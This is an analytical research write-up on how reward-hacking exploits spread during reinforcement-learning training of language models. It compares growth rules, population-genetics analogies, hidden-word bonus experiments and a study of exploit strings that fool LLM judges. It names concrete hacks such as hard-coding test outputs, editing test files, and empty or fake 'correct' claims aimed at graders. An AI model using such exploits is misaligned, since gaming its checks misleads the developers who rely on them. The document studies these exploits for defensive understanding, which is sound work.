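# Where bandit and population-genetic models of reward hacking break down in language-model training

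## The simple models and what they predict

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns a high score in training without doing the task its designers intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each one, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Developers now train language models this way on programming and mathematics, because a computer program can grade the answers. The grader only approximates what the developer wants, and sometimes there is an easier way to score well than doing the work.

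In a simple example, a coding model receives a problem and writes a program, and a grader runs a set of unit tests on it. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Each such attempt is called a rollout. In nearly all rollouts the model tries to solve the problem, but in one out of a thousand it writes code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, which earns a reward of 1 without solving the problem. That output is an exploit, and the share of rollouts that contain it, here 0.1%, is the model's propensity for it.

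On a problem too hard for the model to solve honestly, only the exploit earns a reward, so training will make it more common. The timing is less obvious, and we can describe it by its delay and abruptness. The delay is the number of training steps before the exploit becomes common. Abruptness is how short the climb from rare to dominant is relative to that delay. A long delay followed by a short climb is hard for a developer to catch by inspecting a few rollouts now and then, because they will show almost no sign of the exploit until it is close to dominant.

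### A training run as a two-armed bandit

The simplest mathematical model of this process is a bandit. A player chooses among a few slot-machine levers, called arms, each with its own fixed average payout, and gradually comes to favor the better ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give two reasons for using a bandit to describe language models. The first is that the grader scores only the finished response, so the whole response can count as one action. The second is that the vast number of texts a model can produce for one prompt tend to fall into a small number of recurring approaches, each of which can serve as an arm. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) makes a similar simplification, using one softmax over whole responses in place of a real model's long chain of word-by-word choices.

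Two arms are enough here: the exploit, with probability p, and everything else, with probability 1 − p. A softmax gives each arm an adjustable number, called a logit, and makes the arm's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. The exploit's logit minus the other arm's then equals the log-odds of the exploit, ln(p/(1 − p)). The reward gap, D, is the exploit's average reward minus the average reward of everything else. In the coding example, D is 1 on a hopeless problem. The model's expected reward is a constant plus pD, so any method that increases expected reward will raise p when D is positive.

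How fast p rises depends on how the method turns reward into changes in the logits. The derivative dp/dt equals p(1 − p) times the speed at which the logits move apart, where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

### Three growth rules

The natural gradient is a version of gradient ascent that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output probabilities, and not by how much it changes the logits. With two arms it drives the logits apart at the constant speed D, which gives

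dp/dt = D p(1 − p).

This is the two-type case of the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which each type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the equation with ordinary policy-gradient training and derives its link to the natural gradient. The solution for two types is an S-shaped logistic curve, along which the exploit's share grows exponentially while it is rare.

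The plain gradient works on the logits directly. The slope of pD with respect to the exploit's logit is D p(1 − p), and with respect to the other logit it is the same with a minus sign. The logits therefore separate at speed 2D p(1 − p), and

dp/dt = 2D p²(1 − p)².

Because of the squares, the plain rule is much slower than the replicator equation when p is small, about 500 times slower at 0.1%. Hennes and colleagues trace the slowness to a single extra factor: a softmax policy gradient changes each action's logit in proportion to that action's current probability, so the logits of rare actions hardly change. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, give the equivalent explanation that the gradient on the parameters has exactly the form that the replicator equation gives to the change in probabilities, and the softmax then scales the change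 by the action's probability a second time.

The third rule comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models on gradable tasks. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G rollouts and scores them. It then computes each rollout's group-normalized advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the advantages for rewards of 0 or 1. If a fraction p of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds through an exploit and the other seven fail, the exploit has an advantage of about 2.65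 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.38.

Those two figures would be the same if the exploit earned a tenth of a point, or ten points. When the exploit is the only source of reward differences, the standard deviation is itself D√(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it removes D altogether. What remains is

dp/dt = 2(p(1 − p))^1.5.

Rad and colleagues obtain this rule with a constant of 1 instead of the 2 used here because they use a single logit for the pair of arms, which gives the same curve at half the speed. They also check two features of real GRPO that the derivation leaves out. Clipping, which caps how far one update can change a response's probability, does not alter the rule to leading order as long as steps are small. A KL penalty, which penalizes distance from a reference copy of the model, changes the rule so that the exploit's rate stops between its reference value and 1, where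 the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, likewise describes GRPO's success probability under such a penalty as an iteration with a fixed point.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, offer a tidy way to see what separates these algorithms. With 0/1 rewards, each of them climbs some increasing function of p. REINFORCE, the textbook form of the plain gradient, climbs p itself. GRPO climbs the arcsine of √p, at least for large groups. Fine-tuning only on the successful samples climbs something close to log p. For a single prompt all of these functions peak at p = 1, so the choice has no effect on where training ends. It affects the path, which is to say the delay and the abruptness. (The log version brings exponential early growth back, even with a plain gradient.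 So a slow start is a property of the training algorithm as much as of the exploit.)

### The worked numbers

Each rule can be integrated exactly to give the time p takes to move from one value to another. Under the replicator equation, that time is the change in log-odds divided by D. Under the plain gradient, it is the change in 1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1 − p)), divided by 2D. Under the group-normalized rule, it is the change in (2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p)), an expression that also appears in Rad and colleagues' closed-form solution.

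| Growth rule | Time to 50% from 1% | Time to 50% from 0.1% | Time to 50% from 0.01% | Time from 10% to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural gradient (replicator) | 4.6/D | 6.9/D | 9.2/D | 4.4/D |
| Plain softmax gradient | 54/D | 506/D | 5,009/D | 13.3/D |
| Group-normalized gradient | 9.8 | 32 | 100 | 5.3 |

Waits can be compared within a row but not between rows, because a developer would choose a different learning rate for each method. Making the exploit ten times rarer adds a fixed 2.3/D to the wait under the replicator equation, multiplies it by about ten under the plain gradient, and multiplies it by about three under group normalization. If p is the starting rate, the wait grows as log(1/p), 1/p and 1/√p respectively.

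The last column does not depend on the starting rate, so under every rule a rarer exploit rises more abruptly relative to the wait before it. The size of this effect varies widely, and only the two gradient rules make the rise short compared with the wait. If an exploit starts at 0.1% and reaches half of all rollouts at step 1,000, the climb from 10% to 90% would take about 640 steps under the replicator equation, about 170 under group normalization, and about 26 under the plain gradient.

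D cancels only when nothing but the exploit makes the reward vary. If honest attempts in the coding model succeed 20% of the time, the rewards in a group vary whether or not an exploit is present, and the standard deviation stays near 0.4 while the exploit is rare. The gap D is 0.8, so the normalized gap is about 2, and the exploit follows something close to the plain rule with D = 2. From a 0.1% start, the wait is roughly 250, compared with 32 in the table. Rad and colleagues find the same distinction at the other end of the curve, where a losing arm's remaining share shrinks as 1/t² if nothing else makes the reward vary and as 1/t if something does.

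### Rare exploits in small groups

The square root can also fail to appear even when only the exploit earns a reward, because the third rule assumes that the group's standard deviation is close to its theoretical value. With eight rollouts per group and a propensity of 0.1%, 99.2% of groups contain no exploit. All rewards in such a group are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. *Where Groups Split* (2026) shows that, for 0/1 rewards with success rate p, all G rewards in a group are equal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Even at a success rate of 5%, about two thirds of groups of eight produce no learning signal.

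Davis and Recht's exact expression for finite groups shows that, as p goes to zero, the boost that normalization gives to the gradient levels off at √(G − 1) instead of growing without limit like 1/√p. This ceiling is the advantage of a lone success in its group. Well below a rate of 1/G, GRPO therefore behaves like a plain gradient with a fixed multiplier, and the delay again scales as 1/p. For groups of eight and a starting rate of 0.1%, integrating their expression gives a wait of about 193 instead of 32, while the climb from 10% to 90% barely changes, at about 6.4. Small groups thus make the takeover look more abrupt by lengthening the delay without much changing the rise.

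Exposure is the propensity to exploit times the chance that the exploit is rewarded. It can also be expressed as the number of rewarded exploits per training step. A step with 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt produces 512 rollouts. If 0.1% of them contain the exploit, it appears about once every two steps on average, so early growth depends on a handful of events. The smooth curves describe the average over many runs, and a single run can be well ahead of or behind them.

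These curves have been derived more often than they have been tested directly on language models. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the grader's verdicts. Their theory depends on one number, J, the chance that a correct program passes minus the chance that an incorrect one does. With a perfect grader (J = 1), accuracy on held-out problems rose from about 12.8% to 20.8%. At J = 0 it hardly moved, and at J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. These results are good evidence for the sign of the growth rule, since wrong programs took over when they received slightly more reward on average. They are not evidence about the delay before a rare behavior spreads, because about 87% of the model's answers were wrong at the outset and the flips rewarded all wrong programs alike.

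### The same curves in population genetics

The first of the three rules was already known in biology. Haldane's *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection* (1924) considers an asexual population of two types, A and B. For every A that survives, 1 − k Bs survive, where k is called the coefficient of selection. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1/(1 − k) each generation, so the log-odds of A rise by about k, which is the replicator equation with k in place of D. For k = 0.001, Haldane calculated that A would take 9,184 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population, and the replicator formula gives 9,190.

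In bandit terms, a type is an arm, its fitness is its expected reward, and the population is the collection of rollouts. This works because, as Bouteiller and colleagues explain, drawing a random individual from a population in which each type plays one fixed action is the same as drawing an action from a single random policy whose action probabilities equal the type frequencies. The rise of a favored type from rare to dominant is called a selective sweep. Haldane's example was the dark form of the peppered moth, which appeared in Manchester in 1848 and had replaced the pale form there by about the end of the century. Assuming the dark form was at most 1% of the population at the start and at least 99% fifty generations later, he inferred a selection coefficient of at least a third.

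Favored recessive genes spread slowly at first, as exploits do under the plain gradient, though the analogy between genetics and reward hacking usually omits them. A recessive gene has its effect only in individuals that carry two copies, and Haldane found selection on such genes very ineffective while they are rare. The frequency q of a favored recessive grows at a rate of k q²(1 − q), and its delay scales as 1/q. The same squared term slows a rare exploit, because in both cases the advantage is proportional to current frequency. Saying that "an exploit spreads like a favored mutant" therefore does not settle the timing, since favored dominant and recessive genes have very different waits.

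Luck also affects whether a new mutant spreads, because it begins as one individual that may leave no offspring however good its genes are. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* credits R. A. Fisher with the first analysis of this, as a branching process in which each carrier leaves a random number of descendants, m on average, with a selective advantage s = m − 1. Kimura later derived a general formula in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (1962). In a large population, a mutant with a small advantage s survives with a probability of about 2s, a result Kimura credits to Haldane's 1927 work. A mutant with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 98% chance of disappearing. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* divides 2s by the variance in offspring number, so more erratic reproduction makes survival less likely. But Kimura showed that once a mutant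 has become numerous, selection almost certainly carries it to fixation.

Rad and colleagues draw a parallel between GRPO and population genetics. Sampling a finite number of rollouts adds random fluctuations around the average curve. These fluctuations have the same mathematical form as genetic drift in the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of a finite population, and their size is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

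The biological analogy already starts to fail here, because moths are separate individuals that inherit from their parents, while rollouts have no descendants and are all samples from one set of parameters. Rewarding one rollout changes the parameters that generate every later rollout. A mutant that is absent from a generation is gone until the mutation recurs, but an exploit can be absent from a batch and still be about as likely in the next one. For example, an exploit with a 0.1% rate will be absent from a batch of 512 rollouts about 60% of the time, and its probability in the next batch will still be 0.1% or close to it.

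A softmax also never brings an arm's probability to exactly zero. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) apply these equations to selection among whole policies and note that the weights stay strictly positive at any finite time. Bad luck therefore delays an exploit but does not remove it, although the exploit's probability can fall so low that no run of practical length would sample it. Rad and colleagues treat the limiting case, in which an arm that starts at zero stays there, as a barrier that this kind of training cannot cross.

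### Four simplifications

All three rules treat the exploit as a single arm, but a real coding model can hard-code one answer or all of them, edit the test file, or make the program exit before the tests run, and each trick can be written in many ways. Counting these as one arm or fifty makes no difference to the replicator equation, provided they earn the same reward, but it does affect the two gradient rules. In Rad and colleagues' version with many arms, the factor of 2 becomes a sum of two concentration terms, one for each side. Each term equals 1 if a single arm holds all of that side's probability and 1/n if n arms share it equally. If the exploit and everything else are each split into ten equal variants, the initial growth is ten times slower. Nobody knows how to count the arms in a neural network, and the variants of an exploit probably share much of their computation, so the predicted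 delay for a family of exploits is much less certain than the table suggests.

The models also treat each prompt as a separate bandit, with nothing shared between prompts. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of rollouts and each visit to a problem samples eight rollouts, a given problem would yield its first exploit after about 125 visits on average. Rad and colleagues' runs visited each problem twice. If prompts were separate, a rare exploit would almost never take over in a run of ordinary length, so any takeover must rely on what the model carries over from one problem to the next.

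The worked example uses an all-or-nothing reward, but an exploit may instead add a small bonus to a response that is good or bad on its merits. The exploit's reward gap is then a small part of the variation within a group, D no longer cancels, and it is no longer clear that the exploit and the honest work compete.

Finally, the simple models assume that the reward stays fixed. In practice, developers patch their environments by changing the grader so that an exploit stops earning reward, and the value of the alternatives to cheating changes as a model gets better at its task. Hennes and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a learner that plays matching pennies against an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Trained with a plain softmax gradient, the learner is slow to switch, because it rarely plays tails by the time tails starts to win. Adding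 a third, useless action makes the learner do so much worse that its losses, compared with the best fixed choice, grow in proportion to the length of the game. In genetics, Kimura found that when selection fluctuates strongly enough, even a large population can lose a gene that is favorable on average.

### The predictions

Taken at face value, the models make six claims that a training run could contradict.

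1. A rarer exploit has a longer delay. A tenfold lower starting rate adds a constant to the delay under the replicator equation, multiplies it by about ten under the plain gradient, and multiplies it by about three under group normalization with large groups.
2. A larger reward gap shortens the delay in proportion under the first two rules. Under group normalization the size of the gap makes no difference, as long as the exploit is the only source of reward differences.
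3. When the starting rate is far below one over the group size, the delay under GRPO goes as 1/p, and at a given learning rate it shrinks roughly as the square root of the group size.
4. The rise from 10% to 90% takes the same time whatever the starting rate, so exploits that start rarer take over more abruptly. From 0.1%, the rise lasts about 64% as long as the wait to reach 50% under the replicator equation, 17% under group normalization and 3% under the plain gradient.
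5. Once an exploit has started to rise it keeps rising until it dominates, unless a KL penalty holds it at some intermediate level. Among exploits that earn the same reward, the one with the highest starting rate gets there first, and under the two gradient rules it also increases its lead over the others.
6. If a patch reverses the reward gap without changing its size, the exploit retraces its curve downward. An exploit that training has pushed down for a given time then needs the same time to climb back if the reward returns. If the patch only brings the exploit level with everything else, so that D is zero, its rate stays where it was.

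## A hidden reward for one word: the closest match to a single arm

To test these predictions we need an exploit with a known starting rate and several training runs that differ in little else. The best match so far is a set of small experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from a company that offers hosted reinforcement learning. The experimenters gave a model a writing task and secretly paid it a bonus for using one arbitrary word, such as "silver". The training reward was

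(1 − w) × visible + w × hidden,

where the visible score measured how well the response followed the stated instructions, the hidden score was 1 if the word appeared and 0 if it did not, and w was a weight that the experimenters chose. The model never received any mention of the bonus. Apart from one set of runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, they used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small open model, and trained it for 100 steps on batches of 128 rollouts.

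A hidden reward for one word is about as close as a language model gets to a single arm. The word is either in the response or not, every instance earns the same bonus, and there is no family of variants. This also makes it an unusually easy exploit, because the model only has to write a word it already knows, while a coding model that hard-codes test outputs has to work out something about its grader. The bonus is also all-or-nothing, and Prime Intellect lists exploits with continuous rewards as future work.

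### Delay and starting rate

To compare starting rates, the experimenters dropped the detailed instructions and asked for a story about an ancient forest. They first rewarded several words at once, and the words most associated with forests spread fastest. Then they trained on each word separately. They had picked the words by trial and error to cover a wide range of starting rates.

| Word | Starting rate | Steps to 50% | Observed ÷ replicator | Observed ÷ plain gradient | Observed ÷ group-normalized |
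| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – | – | – |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 4.5 | 1.32 | 3.5 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 4.3 | 0.51 | 2.3 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 8.2 | 0.39 | 3.0 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 7.8 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 15.5 | 0.31 | 4.0 |

The last three columns divide the observed delay by the delay that each growth rule predicts, with D set to 1 and Tuesday's delay set to 100 steps. The size of these ratios means nothing, since it depends on the learning rate. But if a rule is right about how delay depends on starting rate, its ratio should be the same in every row. ("Whisper" started above 50%, so it tests nothing.)

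Under the replicator equation, the ratio more than triples from the top of the table to the bottom, because the rare words took much longer than a logarithmic delay would predict. Under the plain gradient, it falls by a factor of more than four. The group-normalized rule, with its delay of 1/√p, fits best. Its ratio stays between 2.3 and 3.5 for four of the words and reaches 4.0 only for "Tuesday".

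The starting rates are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. All six match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which is five batches of 128. The post does not give the sample size, but if it was 640, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. A single appearance is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so the high ratio for "Tuesday" is weak evidence against the square-root rule. If the word's true rate was half the measured one, the ratio would be 2.8, in the middle of the others.

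Counting error cannot explain the replicator equation's poor fit, however. "Forgotten" and "midnight" appeared 50 and 10 times, so their rates are known more precisely. If the equation's speed is estimated from those two words, a delay of 45 steps would require "copper" to start at about 0.004%, and a word that rare would have roughly one chance in 4,000 of appearing twice in 640 stories.

The plain gradient is harder to rule out, because most of its misfit comes from "forgotten". Over the other four words its ratio varies by a factor of 1.9, against 1.7 for the normalized rule. A fixed start-up delay, which could arise if the learning rate rose gradually over the first steps, would also matter most for the word with the shortest delay. With a start-up delay of nine steps and a speed fitted to "forgotten" and "midnight", the plain rule gives 37 steps for "ocean", 51 for "copper" and 92 for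 "Tuesday". That is closer for "Tuesday" than the normalized rule, which gives about 71 if the other four words set its speed. Prime Intellect does not report such a warm-up. It also reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, so chance could account for differences of this size.

According to the post, each doubling of the starting rate saves three to five steps above about 1%, and the relationship flattens below that. The table agrees with the first claim but doesn't fit the second well. Going from 1.56% to 0.16% adds more than 82 steps, or about 25 for each halving. The only flat stretch is between "ocean" and "copper", where the comparison is between three appearances and two. The post's explanation, that an early search phase takes up most of the time at low starting rates, fits a delay that grows more steeply as the rate falls. Perhaps "flattens" describes a plot with the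 steps on the horizontal axis.

Prime Intellect also concludes that no exploit is too rare to be amplified. The experiment supports this down to a rate of about one story in 640, or about one appearance of the word every five steps. A word that appears in 0.001% of stories would come up about once every 780 steps, so a 100-step run would probably never reward it.

### Where a square root could come from

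In the simple models, the 1/√p delay comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. Prime Intellect's training code does not do this by default. *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, documentation from the same month as the experiment, gives the default advantage as the reward minus the average for that prompt, and includes the division only as an example of a custom function. Prime Intellect's documentation from November 2026 has the same default. This version of GRPO is called Dr. GRPO. The post does not state which advantage its runs used, but its learning rate of 0.0001 matches the default in Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations*, which hints that the experimenters kept the standard settings.

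If they did, the runs should have followed the plain rule. Switching the division on might not have changed that, because the sample configuration in the same documentation uses eight rollouts per prompt, and groups that small bring back the plain rule's 1/p delay for rare words. So either the square root is a chance result of a few noisy points, or something else in the training produces it.

One candidate is the optimizer, commonly Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradient usually is. *CreditFilter* (2026) proves that, under idealized conditions, multiplying every gradient in a run by the same constant leaves Adam's steps unchanged. The steps for a rare word therefore depend on the average gradient relative to its typical size, not on the gradient's absolute size. When only the word earns a reward, the average gradient shrinks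 in proportion to p. The typical size comes mostly from random differences between rollouts and shrinks only as √p. Their ratio therefore also shrinks as √p, the same dependence that group normalization gives in large groups.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation works as an adaptive gradient. We can only guess whether any of this happened in the forest runs, because the post does not name its optimizer. The result in *CreditFilter* also does not hold when the gradient's size changes partway through a run, as it does when an exploit rapidly becomes more common.

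A second candidate is a filter in Prime Intellect's hosted service that drops rollouts with zero advantage before they reach the update. If the code then averages over the remaining text, as the November documentation describes, groups without the word do not dilute the groups that contain it. This would narrow the gap between "forgotten" and "midnight", since both words appear in most batches. It would have little effect on "Tuesday", which is missing from about four in five batches at the start.

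These possibilities predict different delays for rarer words. At a starting rate of 0.01%, a square-root rule at the speed seen here predicts a delay of a little under 300 steps, while the plain rule with its start-up time predicts about 1,300. A longer run on one rarer word, repeated a few times, would help a lot in telling them apart.

### The peak in variance

The experimenters also tracked how much the hidden score varied within groups. In every run where the exploit took over, this variance peaked within two steps of what Prime Intellect calls liftoff, when the word appeared in 34% to 58% of responses. The post treats this as the mechanism behind its other findings.

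Most of the coincidence between the variance peak and liftoff follows from arithmetic. The variance of an all-or-nothing score is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and stays at about 90% of its maximum or higher between 34% and 58%. Liftoff is defined as the point where the word's rate crosses 50% and stays above it. Any all-or-nothing exploit that takes over will therefore show a variance peak close to liftoff, so the peak can't be used to distinguish one growth rule from another.

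Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, the update for a prompt is exactly the average gradient direction of the successful rollouts minus that of the failed ones, multiplied by a single number. That number is the group's standard deviation under GRPO and its variance under Dr. GRPO. With the default code, then, the plotted variance is the multiplier on the update when the word is the only source of reward differences. The variance gives a developer no early warning, because while an exploit is rare, its variance is almost equal to its rate and the two rise together.

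The speed of the rise is more useful for telling the three rules apart. Prime Intellect reports that "silver" went from near zero to about half of responses in roughly 20 steps. One of the "silver" runs reached 50% at step 58. If the word started somewhere between 0.1% and 1%, its rate at step 38 would be 8% to 17% under the replicator equation, 0.8% to 7% under the normalized rule and 0.3% to 3% under the plain gradient. "Near zero" fits the two gradient rules better. This check is rough because the post does not give the starting rate.

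### Competition with the visible task

In the forest runs, the bonus had little or nothing to compete with. The "silver" runs used prompts with formatting rules that a program could check. One prompt asked for exactly five lowercase sentences on the benefits of exercise, with no commas and several other restrictions. The experimenters kept the prompts and the hidden word the same and changed only how the checks counted toward the visible score.

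| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

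The word adds the same bonus in all five rows. Unless writing "silver" makes a response fail a check, the reward gap D is also the same, so a single arm that follows the replicator equation or the plain gradient should take the same time in each row. But the delay doubled between the first row and the last. The exploit spread fastest when the model couldn't make progress on the visible task, either because nearly every response failed or because every response already passed.

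Prime Intellect's explanation is that the two rewards compete for the small amount of information each update carries. This can't be literally true with a plain gradient, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Even if the model has a lot to learn from the visible reward, that reward only adds its own gradient and leaves the hidden reward's gradient unchanged. The rewards can compete only if something rescales the total gradient.

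Dividing by the group's standard deviation would do this. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show that when GRPO adds uncorrelated rewards together, the correlation between each reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Rewards that vary a lot therefore dominate the update. In one test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with rewards for accuracy and readability. Readability varied more, and the model learned to raise its readability score by not writing Japanese at all. By the same formula, a visible score that differs a lot between responses would leave "silver" with a smaller share of the advantage.

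The default training code does not include the division, but the effect may not depend on it. Ichihara and colleagues also ran a 50-armed bandit with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, failed to learn the less noisy rewards or learned them slowly, as GRPO did. If the "silver" runs used Adam, the optimizer could have had a similar effect. Variation in the visible score would make gradients typically larger for the parameters that both rewards use, so Adam would take smaller steps in response to the hidden reward.

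The last two rows of the table do not fit the competition explanation well. If learning from the visible reward delays the exploit, then the average of all checks, which rose by 0.28, should have delayed it longer than the average of seven, which rose by 0.18. Instead, the delay was 19 steps shorter, though that could be noise because no runs were repeated. The gap between 38 and 77 steps is harder to attribute to chance, and the first three rows, where the model could learn little from the visible score, all have shorter delays than the last two.

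In another run, the experimenters added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver". In a one-arm model, this should slow the exploit down because using the word now lowers the visible score, but Prime Intellect found that it helped the exploit. According to the post, so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the rule capped the visible score, and once that score stopped rising, only the bonus was left to gain. There may also be a simpler reason. A rule that forbids a known exploit discourages it only if the model can satisfy the rule by leaving the exploit out, and five sentences of eight to fifteen words are hard to write without a single "v". Many responses probably broke the rule anyway, so adding "silver" to them did not lower their score.

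Instructions in the prompt also changed the delay, and the single-arm model may still explain this. In the 1B model, "silver" took off at step 64 with no system message, at step 41 when the model was told not to write about metals or metallic colors, and at step 51 when it was told it could optimize for any scoring pattern. Prime Intellect suspects that naming metals makes "silver" more likely despite the "do not". If so, the ban only raised the starting rate, and an increase by a factor of 2.4 under the square-root rule, or about 1.6 under the plain one, would explain the earlier takeoff. Measuring how often the untrained model writes "silver" under each prompt would test this, but the post does not include those rates. In the 3B model, the ban also brought takeoff forward, from step 66 to step 53. But with permission to optimize, "silver" did not take off within 100 steps, the opposite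 of the 1B result.

### Words that nobody rewarded

Rewarding "Tuesday" also changed the frequencies of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points each, though none of them was rewarded. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12, and "river" and "whisper" by 10 each, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. A two-armed bandit model groups all these words into a single "everything else" arm, so it can't explain why some became more common and others less.

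The likely reason is that a word has to fit the story around it. A day of the week has no natural place in a tale about an ancient forest, so the model had to write a different kind of story. Prime Intellect thinks the stories containing "Tuesday" were specific, adventurous ones with iron and rivers, and that they displaced more atmospheric fairy tales with crystals and lanterns. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a neutral gene spreads because it sits near a favored one. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such effect, although the word was nearly as rare at the start. A copper key or copper-colored leaves fit into the stories the model was already writing.

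A word's rate can therefore grow because the model uses the word more often in its usual stories, or because it shifts toward stories in which the word is already more common. "Tuesday" seems to have depended heavily on the second, which may be part of why it took longer than the square-root rule predicts, though the uncertainty in its starting rate is enough to explain the delay. The post suggests that developers could watch for such side effects when they cannot measure an exploit directly. For example, a sudden increase in mentions of iron in forest stories would be a clue that something was wrong with the reward. This method would have missed "copper", which reached half of all stories in less than half the time with almost no change in the other words.

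## Fourteen loopholes in a grading model: which is exploited first and which wins

The bonus for "silver" or "Tuesday" came every time the word appeared, so those exploits differed only in how often the model wrote them. Real graders are less consistent, and a model can usually exploit the same one in several ways. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied this using language models as graders, known as judges. A judge checks whether a model's answer matches a reference answer. It can recognize correct answers in forms that a fixed rule would miss, but it may also accept an answer with no content, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

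Lyu and colleagues assembled 14 families of such exploits, all from earlier tests of judges. Some are only symbols or gibberish, some are written as instructions to the grader, and some are bare claims of success, such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." None contains any work on the problem. The experimenters showed each judge one fixed string per family on 471 mathematics problems. A judge's false-positive rate for a family is the share of these problems on which it accepted that family's string as a correct answer.

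The model in training was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses to the candidate problems belonged to any of the 14 exploit families, so the experimenters raised its propensity for each family by fine-tuning. They used 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, after replacing some of them with exploit strings. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the model so that every family had each share once. The rotation kept a family's propensity unrelated to how easily it fools a judge.

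The experimenters then trained each version with GRPO for 300 steps, using 32 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt, and the judge's verdict as the only reward. Every ten steps they tested the model on 200 outputs. A family's onset was the first of two consecutive tests in which the share of its accepted wrong answers was at least five percentage points above its starting value. Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four judges with hard and easy problems and three random seeds, nine used three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls with no exploits in the fine-tuning data.

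### Exposure, worked through one run

Lyu and colleagues based their predictions on exposure, counted in rewarded exploits per step. With 256 rollouts per step, a family's exposure at the start of training is

256 × propensity × false-positive rate.

In one later run, for example, the experimenters put only two families into the fine-tuning data, the authority claim quoted above and an empty proof, "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems", which listed no theorems. The judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accepted the authority claim on 61% of problems and the empty proof on 90%, so an audit of the judge alone would have flagged the empty proof as the greater danger. But the fine-tuned model wrote the authority claim in 2.16% of its responses and the empty proof in only 0.39%, so the exposures were 256 × 0.0216 × 0.61 ≈ 3.37 and 256 × 0.0039 × 0.90 ≈ 0.9. Before training,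 the experimenters predicted that the authority claim would take off first, at about step 81. It did take off first, but at step 50.

They ran six tests of this kind, choosing each pair so that exposure disagreed with either the false-positive rate or the propensity.

| Judge | Family with higher exposure | Its rival | Predicted onset (90% window) | Actual onset | Rival's onset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
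| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Authority claim, 3.33 | Empty proof, 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Authority claim, 3.37 | Empty proof, 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{", 4.33 | "Thought process:", 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{", 4.55 | "Thought process:", 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty proof, 3.23 | Fake system notice, 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 | none |
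| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty proof, 3.66 | Fake system notice, 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 | none |

In all six runs, the family with the higher exposure was exploited first. The winning family had the lower false-positive rate in the first four runs and the lower propensity in the last two.

### Which family took off first

Exploits took off in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first family to take off was the one with the highest exposure. That family also had the highest false-positive rate in six of these runs and the highest propensity in two. In the other five runs, it had neither.

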